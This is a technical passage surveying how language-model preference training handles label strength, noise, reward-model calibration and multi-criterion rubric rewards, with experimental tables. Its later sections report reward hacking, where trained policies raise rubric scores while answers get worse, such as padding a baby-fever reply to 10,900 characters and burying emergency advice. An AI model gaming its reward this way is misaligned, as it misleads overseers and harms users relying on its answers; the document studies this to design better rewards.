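The difference between the two log-ratios equals the log-odds of the preference divided by $\beta$. Equivalently, the policy's odds of giving $y_1$ rather than $y_2$ are the reference policy's odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$.

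With $\beta = 0.1$, that power is 10. If 60% of people prefer $y_1$, the preference odds are 1.5, and the policy's odds grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the dataset records that preference as 95%, the factor is $19^{10}$, or about 6 trillion. Even recording 65% instead of 60% raises the factor from 58 to 488.

A label of $p = 1$, meaning certainty, requires the infinite gap described in the first section. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* that reward models have the same problem.

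Real training runs stop long before the odds have changed by a factor of trillions, and all pairs share the same parameters. In a short run, the strength of each pair's push matters more than its final target. The derivative also gives this strength. At the start $h$ is zero, so the strength is $p - 0.5$, which is 0.1 for a 60% preference and 0.45 for a 95% preference. If the dataset records only a winner and a loser, the strength is 0.5 for every pair, which is nearly right for the 95% preference but five times too strong for the 60% preference.

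### Soft labels

Many datasets originally include ratings that show how much better one response is than another. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one pair of acrostic poems on the letters ABC has ratings of 10 and 1, and another has ratings of 10 and 7. Once a pipeline reduces both pairs to "chosen" and "rejected", the size of the rating gap no longer affects the loss.

Kim and colleagues keep the difference by giving each pair a *soft label*, a target probability below 1. They compute it as $p = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the two ratings and $\gamma$ sets how quickly $p$ approaches 1 as the gap widens. In the example, the gap of 9 points gives a preference of about 95% and the gap of 3 points gives about 70%. The loss is the average DPO loss above, with this $p$. At $\gamma = 0$ every pair gets a label of 50%, and as $\gamma$ grows the method approaches ordinary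 DPO.

The tests of soft labels used two datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the answers are Reddit comments and the ratings come from users' votes. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, judged by GPT-4, for Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters.

| Model | Preference data | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with soft labels |
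|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| 2B | Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7B | GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 7B | Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

With Reddit votes, ordinary DPO made the larger model worse, while training on the same pairs with soft labels improved it. Kim and colleagues had sampled the pairs evenly across vote differences, so many were near-ties, and they suggest that noise in human preferences explains the result. Soft labels helped only slightly with GPT-4's ratings.

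Soft labels help only if their probabilities are about right, so $\gamma$ needs fitting. Kim and colleagues chose it by accuracy on held-out pairs, which checks the probabilities only indirectly because accuracy depends only on order. No value of $\gamma$ can correct the direction of a label, so if Reddit users vote for jokes, soft labels still favor jokes and only record that preference more precisely.

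### Margins in the reward model's loss

Some annotators grade their preferences in words, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of using these grades to train a reward model. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers, the ordinary loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$.

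Llama 2 subtracts from the score gap $\Delta$ a margin $m$ that grows with the grade, which gives the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. A pair with a strong preference then keeps a sizable gradient until $\Delta$ is well above $m$. HelpSteer2 instead multiplies the loss by the grade, so a strong preference counts two or three times as much as a weak one. Both changes affect how much each pair influences training, but both losses keep falling as $\Delta$ grows, so neither gives $\Delta$ a finite target. Soft labels do give it one. Labels of 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% for the four grades correspond to target score gaps of 0.6, 1.1, 1.7 and 2.9.

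Afsharrad and colleagues object that all of these numbers are arbitrary, because the data don't show whether "significantly better" means 95% or 80%. They propose to learn the meaning of each grade along with the scores. Cut points divide the possible values of $\Delta$ into intervals, one for each grade, and the probability of a grade is the difference between two logistic functions centred on the ends of its interval. The best $\Delta$ for a pair graded "slightly better" is then finite and lies between that grade's two cut points. The method also needs a penalty on large cut points. Without one, once every pair lies in its correct interval, scaling up all scores and cut points keeps lowering the loss, so they grow without limit.

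The next table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The reward models are built on three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Built on | Subtracted margin | Weighted loss | Soft labels | Learned cut points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 |
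| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 |

Learned cut points come first in three of the six rows. Soft labels come last in four rows and first in one, though they did much better in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible because this table measures how well reward models rank answers, while Kim and colleagues measured trained policies. Still, they suggest that no way of encoding preference strength is reliably best.

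The reward model with learned cut points made fewer and smaller mistakes than one trained on plain winners and losers. It ranked 282 benchmark pairs wrongly instead of 433, and on the pairs it got wrong, its average margin in favour of the wrong answer was 0.5 instead of 3.8. As Bradley–Terry probabilities, those margins mean 62% confidence in the wrong answer instead of 98%.

Part of this improvement may be only a change of scale. Dividing all scores by seven would shrink the margins on wrongly ranked pairs by the same factor without changing any ranking, and a smaller $\beta$ would then cancel the effect on the policy. The penalty on large cut points also keeps scores small. The average margins on wrongly ranked pairs can't show how much of the improvement is due to scale unless they are compared with the margins on correctly ranked pairs.

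Afsharrad and colleagues also tried training an ordinary reward model first and fitting the cut points afterwards. On 448 held-out pairs, the jointly trained model predicted the annotator's grade to within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of three models with cut points fitted afterwards. Late fitting is limited because it changes only the grade assigned to each margin. It can relabel a margin of 2 as "slightly better", but it can't correct the reward model for giving the wrong one of two pairs the larger margin.

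### The same order on a different scale

A *monotone rescaling* stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order. Ranking accuracy stays the same, but in RLHF the target policy changes.

If a score orders all of a prompt's answers exactly as the goal does, no monotone rescaling can make it harmful. Two quantities that always rise together have a covariance of at least zero under any policy, so by the covariance rule the average goal value never falls. Rescaling can do harm only when the score ranks some answers wrongly. The score $S_3$ from the previous section gives 7, 7, 10 and 4 to answers with goal values 3, 2, 1 and 0. Raising the third score from 10 to 20 changes the initial covariance with the goal from 0.75 to −0.5, so training lowers the average goal value from the first step. Lowering it to 7.5 instead raises the covariance to 1.06. All three versions rank the answers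 in the same order and differ only in how strongly they favour the overrated answer.

The scale of the scores also determines how far training moves the policy on each prompt relative to the others. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and on both the goal varies equally and the score tracks it perfectly, but the scores spread ten times as widely on one prompt as on the other. For small movements, the gain on a prompt is proportional to the spread of its scores, and the KL divergence is proportional to the square of that spread. The prompt with the wider spread therefore accounts for 99% of the policy's divergence, and the average gain is 77% of what equal spreads would give for the same total divergence.

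*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes such differences by replacing each answer's score with the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. The resulting "calibrated reward" lies between 0 and 1, keeps the order of the answers, and stays the same under any monotone rescaling of the original score. If no two answers tie, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so no prompt dominates because its scores are on a larger scale.

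A reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons gave scores that were far from evenly spread. When it scored 100 answers to each of ten random prompts, the scores differed considerably from the answers' ranks on most prompts, and the size of the difference varied from prompt to prompt. Training a PaLM 2 model on scores converted to ranks gave a higher win rate than several competing methods at the same KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and about the same win rate on summarisation. A larger reward model picked the winning answers, and it agreed with human labels only about 77% of the time.

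The conversion needs many samples. With 100 answers per prompt, the bound that Balashankar and colleagues derive limits the error to about 14 percentage points, with 95% probability. The conversion also discards information about how much better one answer is than another. An answer that narrowly beats 90 near-identical alternatives gets the same 0.9 as one that is far better than 90 poor ones, so prompts on which the choice hardly matters count as much as prompts on which it matters a lot. "Calibrated" here means that the score matches the share of answers beaten, not the share of people who prefer the answer. GRPO's standardised scores equalise prompts in a similar way, and the two methods performed about equally well.

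### How well calibrated reward models are

A reward model can be well calibrated on data similar to its training data. Anthropic's 2022 reward models, which had up to 52 billion parameters, predicted crowdworkers' choices with almost the right confidence when trained only on helpfulness comparisons. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. But accuracy fell on pairs in which both answers had high scores, and a policy produces more such pairs as it improves.

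The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the absolute difference between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by bin size. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0.

Thies and colleagues computed calibration error for the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones. They converted the four answers' scores into probabilities of being the best answer and compared these with how often each answer was correct. Models with a low calibration error also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strong, but some models did well on one measure and less well on the other.

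The link also varied by task, and was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, which a score can track, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer completely wrong. They do not determine how miscalibration affects a policy trained on these scores. They also measure calibration against a benchmark's answer key. A reward model that assigns 60% to an answer because 60% of people prefer it would look underconfident if the key always lists that answer as correct.

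An average over many pairs can hide systematic errors. To look for them, *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. These votes give each model an Elo rating, and the ratings of two models imply how often one should beat the other. When five reward models scored answers to 805 prompts, average scores generally rose with Elo ratings, but some models scored much better than their ratings justified. The clearest case was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that had itself gone through preference training. Against GPT-4o-mini, the gap between its win rate according to the reward models and the rate implied by Elo was 16% to 64% of the larger of the two models' expected win rates.

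Their correction subtracts a constant from the scores of the overrated model's answers, chosen so that the average predicted win rate matches the Elo figure. Unlike a monotone rescaling, this correction can reverse the order of two answers. They then relabel pairs with the corrected scores and train the reward model further on those pairs. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in chosen answers as in rejected ones before the correction, and 0.6 times as often after it.

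Zhu and colleagues tested whether this helps a policy. They had Gemma and GPT-4o-mini answer about 20,000 prompts, ranked the answers with the original or the corrected reward model, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions, the share of instructions followed rose from 72.1% to 72.3% with the original reward model and to 74.5% with the corrected one. On the strictest measure, which requires the model to follow every instruction in a prompt exactly, the score fell from 56.8% to 56.2% with the original reward model and rose to 57.7% with the corrected one.

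DPO ignores margins, so the gain must have come from pairs whose winner changed, and it is little evidence about calibration itself. The correction also uses a single rating for each model across all subjects, although the size of the bias differed widely between subjects. On a scale where 0 means agreement with Elo, the bias was 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning and 0.89 for factual questions. Using a separate constant for each category improved the reward model's benchmark accuracy by a further 0.9 points.

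### Random label flips

Annotators also make plain mistakes. Suppose each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of what the answers contain. A preference of $p$ then appears in the data as

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

If fewer than half the labels flip, the majority still favours the same answer, but by a smaller margin. The factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is Youden's $J$ for a verifier that errs equally often in both directions. The next table shows what flipping 30% of the labels does to DPO's optimum at $\beta = 0.1$.

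| True preference | Policy's odds multiplied by | Preference after flips | Policy's odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58 | 54% | 5 |
| 80% | 1 million | 62% | 134 |
| 95% | 6 trillion | 68% | 1,900 |
| 100% | no limit | 70% | 4,800 |

Label flips shrink the log-odds of clear preferences the most. A 95% preference has 7.3 times the log-odds of a 60% preference before flips, but only 4.7 times after. Lowering $\beta$ can make up for the overall shrinkage but can't restore this ratio. However, flips also give even a certain preference a finite target. Conservative DPO (cDPO), a noise-tolerant version of DPO, deliberately sets a finite target by giving every pair a soft label of $1 - \varepsilon$.

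A reward model trained on partly flipped labels can keep most of its accuracy while its confidence collapses, because most of the labels are still correct. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. But their predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, and at high noise levels, models trained on different datasets had similar confidence.

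On UltraFeedback, the calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. Presumably the original model was overconfident, and the noise happened to make its predictions more realistic. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of a good signal. A model that has learned nothing and assigns 50% to every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order within each pair is random.

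Making up for flipped labels takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This is because flips multiply the average signal per label by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, while the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The increase is about 6 times at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a result of this form for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace the logistic loss with a squared and a hinge loss. In their setting, the prompts form two clusters in the model's internal representation, and the correct choice between two one-token answers depends on the cluster. Let $\gamma$ now measure how tightly the clusters are packed, and let $N$ be the number of labels. If the clusters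 also point in sufficiently different directions, then after a limited number of training steps the share of new pairs that the policy orders wrongly stays close to zero for flip rates up to

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The number of labels needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, up to logarithmic factors. Noise therefore adds more to the number of labels needed when clusters are loosely packed. Near $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the error rises roughly linearly toward one half, the error rate of random guessing.

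Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about possible behaviours of an AI system. In the model's representation, the averages of the two groups of statements were 18.3 apart for willingness to make acausal trades and 5.1 apart for desire to remove safety precautions. With all three losses, accuracy held up to much higher flip rates on the better-separated topic. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both topics better and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model separated them less well and tolerated less.

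These results concern the sign of the implicit reward gap, not its size, so a policy can order every new pair correctly and still have moved much too far on near-ties. The results also assume that label flips are independent of content.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested a different kind of noise by replacing annotators' grades with random ones. Their reward model matched its clean performance with 25% of the grades replaced, and it still learned something useful with 50% replaced. The amount of noise is about the same as in the results with flipped labels, despite the higher percentages. The scale has seven grades, three for each answer and one for a tie, so replacing half of the annotators' grades at random reverses only about 21% of clear preferences.

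### When the judge makes systematic mistakes

Labelling errors in difficult tasks usually depend on the content being labelled. The same judge therefore repeats them, just as a test suite with gaps misses the same bugs on every run, and collecting more labels from that judge won't correct them. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies how DPO performs when the supervision contains such errors.

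One study used small language models as stand-ins for fallible people. In one experiment, Gemma 2B learned from half of the solutions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then wrote its own solutions to the other half. The larger Mistral 7B learned to imitate those flawed solutions through supervised fine-tuning. Mistral became more accurate than Gemma but less accurate than a copy of Mistral trained on correct solutions, which left room for preference training to help.

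A second model built on Gemma 2B judged pairs of answers from Mistral. It had learned to pick correct solutions over worse ones from partly trained copies of the small model. Ye and colleagues kept only the 15% of comparisons on which the judge was most confident. One round of DPO on these gave an accuracy of 36%, compared with 32% when using all the comparisons, so the judge's confidence carried some information.

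Further rounds made the policy worse. The table shows percent accuracy for DPO, three variants meant to handle overfitting or noise better, and Ye and colleagues' alternative.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

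cDPO's soft labels slowed the decline but produced no improvement. rDPO, which reweights the loss to cancel random flips on average, did no better than plain DPO. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the systematic errors, which neither correction was designed to handle. Their tests on database queries, on following instructions safely, and with a 70-billion-parameter student showed the same pattern, with little or no gain over supervised fine-tuning.

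The judge was the main cause. When Ye and colleagues replaced it with an oracle that always picked the better answer, DPO improved the same flawed starting model. The best $\beta$ also changed. Smaller values worked better with the oracle because they let the policy move further from its starting point, but they made the policy worse with the unreliable judge. Only a narrow range of larger values helped with that judge, and they kept the policy too close to its starting point to unlearn the mistakes it had copied.

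*Iterative label refinement* uses the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead of training the policy on them directly. Each round has four steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one model on each half.
2. Let each model answer the prompts it has not seen, so that it can't simply repeat the errors it memorised.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration, and replace the demonstration if the new answer wins. At most 15% of demonstrations change per round, starting with those on which the judge is most confident.
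4. Train a fresh model on the updated demonstrations, starting again from the original pretrained model.

The demonstrations improve on average as long as the judge picks the better answer more than half the time. Each round starts afresh, so the model can change a great deal without building on earlier mistakes. The comparisons are essential, since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced demonstrations without using the judge. Adding parts of the procedure to DPO, such as sampling answers from models trained on separate halves of the data, barely helped, so the advantage does not come from better candidate answers alone. The procedure takes extra computation because each round trains three models.

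DPO did better in a study with people, where it improved on supervised fine-tuning. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison, and Llama 3 70B learned from them over two rounds. One worker, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature, and another later replaced this with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. DPO gained quickly and then levelled off with a small $\beta$, and gained slowly with a large one. Label refinement gained more than DPO did with either. Ye and colleagues think the workers' comparisons were fairly reliable even under time pressure, because the results resembled those with flawed demonstrations and an accurate judge. They tested only DPO, so their work doesn't show whether RLHF with a separate reward model would fail in the same way under a poor judge.

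## Adding several criteria into one score

Few goals can be measured with a single metric, so developers often score answers on several criteria and add up the scores. Even when each criterion is sensible on its own, the total can still favor worse answers.

### How sound criteria make a bad total

The score $S_2$ from the section on covariance gave four answers the values 5, 7, 10 and 4, and its covariance with the goal was zero. It could be the sum of a style metric and an accuracy metric that equals the goal.

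| Answer | Accuracy (= goal) | Style | Sum | Sum after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.16 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1.12 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 | −1.73 |

The covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, standard deviation $\sigma_k$ and correlation $\rho_k$ with the goal, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}\Big(g, \sum_k w_k s_k\Big) = \sigma_g \sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,\rho_k.$$

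In the example, accuracy contributes 1.25 and style contributes −1.25. Style cancels out accuracy, a perfect metric, partly because style scores vary more. Their standard deviation is 2.55, compared with 1.12 for accuracy, so with equal weights style has 2.3 times the influence. The more stylish answers in this group also tend to be less accurate (the correlation is −0.44). No two answers here are equally accurate, although readers may well prefer the more stylish answer when accuracy is equal.

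A sum also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Answer C scores two points lower than A on accuracy but seven points higher on style, so it wins by five.

A criterion uncorrelated with the goal adds to the total score's spread but not to its covariance with the goal, so the policy moves further for the same benefit. Adding one such criterion to a perfect accuracy metric of equal spread lowers the total's correlation with the goal from 1 to 0.71. Adding three, each with that same spread and uncorrelated with the others, lowers it to 0.5, which halves the gain from a given small movement of the policy.

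The usual remedy for unequal scales is to standardize each criterion by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, this raises the covariance from 0 to about 0.63. But the order of the four answers doesn't change, with C still first, so DPO would train on the same pairs. In RLHF, the average goal value now rises from 1.5 to a peak of 1.67 at about $\eta = 0.6$. It returns to 1.5 by about $\eta = 1.55$ and falls toward 1, C's goal value, with stronger training.

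Standardizing amounts to choosing a weight, in this case multiplying the original style scores by 0.44. Any multiplier below 1 makes the initial covariance positive, but only a multiplier below 2/7 ranks A first, and only one below 1/4 puts all four answers in the right order. Nobody could work out these thresholds from the scores alone, without knowing that accuracy is the goal.

### Votes and gates

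Instead of adding scores, developers can let each criterion vote on each pair of answers. The scale of the scores then doesn't matter, because a lead of seven points counts the same as a lead of one. Accuracy and style agree on only two of the six pairs, B over D and C over D. Both preferences are correct, but neither pair includes the best answer, A, so training on them only teaches the policy to avoid D. Voting also counts related criteria twice. If the team adds length as a third criterion, and length ranks the answers the same way style does, the two outvote accuracy whenever they disagree with it, and A loses every comparison. With three criteria, the majority votes can also form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no single score can represent.

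A gate gives credit only to answers that reach a threshold on every criterion, so a high style score can't make up for poor accuracy. If the thresholds for accuracy and style are both 2, A and B pass, and strong training on this score brings the average goal value to 2.5. If the style threshold is raised to 5, only B passes. If the accuracy threshold is then also raised to 3, no answer passes, so they all get the same score and the policy has nothing to learn from.

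In practice, gates have often done worse than sums. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models on rubrics and compared several ways of combining the criteria. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks for writing, conversation, science and medicine.

| Model | Before training | Gate | Lowest criterion only | Equally weighted sum | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
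| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 54.4 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 65.5 | 67.9 |

Huang and colleagues propose adapting the criteria's weights during training, because policies soon satisfy easy criteria such as fluency while hard ones stay unmet. For each group of answers, their method estimates how fully the high-scoring answers satisfy each criterion, as a share $P$ between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly $(1-P)^2$ and rescales the weights to keep their total constant. If two criteria start with equal weights, one satisfied to 50% ends up with about 25 times the weight of one satisfied to 90%.

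For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4% with adaptive weights and 39.2% with fixed ones. The pass rate on easy criteria was nearly the same, at 88.2% and 88.6%. Answers were also about a fifth shorter with adaptive weights. Adaptive weighting is based on the assumption that an unmet criterion deserves more attention, which would be a mistake if the criterion is unmet because it is misguided.

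### Equal weights, unequal influence

A judge model can score answers further apart on some criteria, such as whether they include a date, than on others, such as whether their tone is warm. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *gain* as the average score gap between answers that meet it and answers that don't. In an equally weighted sum, a criterion with twice the gain has twice the influence.

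Equalizing the gains made the rankings worse. The correct order puts answers that meet more criteria first, and with Mistral-7B as the judge, the raw scores ranked 75.3% of answer groups entirely correctly. After Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalize the gains, the figure fell to 70.3%. This is partly because a small gain often means the judge is unsure, and dividing by a small number magnifies the judge's noise.

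To see when unequal gains do harm, suppose answer $i$ meets more criteria than answer $j$. The difference between their totals splits exactly into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{B_{ij}}_{\text{criteria met, at average gain}} + \underbrace{G_{ij}}_{\text{unequal gains}} + \underbrace{E_{ij}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

$G_{ij}$ is positive when the criteria only $i$ meets have high enough gains relative to those only $j$ meets. The judge's raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when $G_{ij}$ was positive and 86.4% when it was negative. Fan and colleagues therefore leave the gains unequal and clip extreme scores, which limits how far a single criterion can separate two answers. Of the methods they compared, this one ranked answers best and produced the policy with the highest score on a writing benchmark.

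Reinforcement learning adds another imbalance, because some rewards are much easier to earn than others. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The policy earned the length reward in full within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Cutting the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

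Two changes helped. The first, GDPO, standardizes each reward within a group of answers before adding the rewards together, whereas GRPO adds them first and standardizes the total. If a group has two answers and one receives no reward, GRPO gives them −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other answer receives one reward or both. GDPO gives the other answer 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. The second change gives the length reward only when the answer is correct. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students.

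| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only both changes together made the model more accurate than it was before training. This gate probably works better than those in Huang and colleagues' comparison because it applies only to the easy reward. A correct answer still earns credit even if it is too long, so the policy can always learn from problems it sometimes solves.

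*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) likewise standardizes each reward separately, so that an easy format reward doesn't outweigh the accuracy reward in image classification. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) finds that standardized rewards still contribute unequally, because a reward affects training only in groups where the answers differ on it. A reward on which answers rarely differ therefore contributes little overall. The method raises the weights of such rewards until all rewards contribute equally. Fan and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, since equal influence isn't always better.

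### Partial credit

Suppose an answer satisfies only one of two required constraints. A sum gives it half the points, while a gate, which requires both, gives it none. Half credit seems fairer and gives the policy something to learn from before it can satisfy both constraints, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also trap the policy.

The covariance rule describes the ideal policy for each strength of the KL penalty, but actual training moves toward that policy in small steps. In the simplest case, where answers share no features, a step of policy-gradient training raises an answer's logit (its log-probability before normalization) at a rate of

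$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big).$$

How fast training raises an answer's logit depends on how common the answer already is as well as on its score. Suppose 1% of answers satisfy both constraints and get a reward of 1, while 20% satisfy one and get 0.5. For simplicity, treat each kind as a single answer, and let the remaining 79% be spread over many different failures that get 0. The average reward is then 0.11. The logit of the half-right answer rises at a rate of $0.20 \times (0.5 - 0.11) = 0.078$, and that of the fully right answer at $0.01 \times (1 - 0.11) \approx 0.009$. After normalization, the fully right answer becomes rarer at first, even though its reward is twice as large. If the half-right answer gets no reward, only the fully right answer's logit rises.

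Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proof assumes a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. To test the idea on a language model, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints each, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

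When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, training with partial credit sometimes taught it only the easier one, while all-or-nothing training taught it both. When the model initially satisfied the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. But starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works, because for some unequal pairs the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. An all-or-nothing reward also can't work if the model never satisfies both constraints at once, because all its answers then score zero.

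### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

Rubrics often contain dozens of criteria, which gives a policy many ways to make up for a serious failing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with the weighted share of satisfied criteria as the reward. One medical run used a strong judge, which agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it compared them using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts when it compared them without the rubric.

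On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that unbalanced rubrics explain this pattern. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, since they did not train on a more balanced rubric.

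Judge errors made things worse. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, overall quality in medicine fell by more than twice as much as with the stronger judge. Early in training, the whole panel rejected 39% of the credit GPT-4o-mini had newly given since the previous checkpoint. By the end, it rejected 65%. A common mistake was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised *coverage*, the standard score on the medical benchmark HealthBench, from 26.6 to 32.1. *Appropriateness*, a score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of this drop to adding the criteria into one score. One of the appropriateness criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead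 of burying it in text. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The problem was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without analyzing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. An answer could therefore drop the most important advice, mention one more item and still score higher.

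They then kept the criteria fixed and changed other parts of the training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating based on the full list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
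| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's proposed method, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The value of meeting one criterion therefore depends on the others in its group, whereas in a sum it is fixed. If a group has three criteria and the model meets two of them 90% and 20% of the time, independently, then meeting the third earns on average only 18% of the group's weight. A model thus gains little from meeting an easy criterion in a group that it usually fails.

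Merging everything into one group gave about the same appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage (33.5). In about two thirds of the answer groups, every answer then received the same reward, so those groups gave the policy no training signal. This is the usual weakness of a strict gate.

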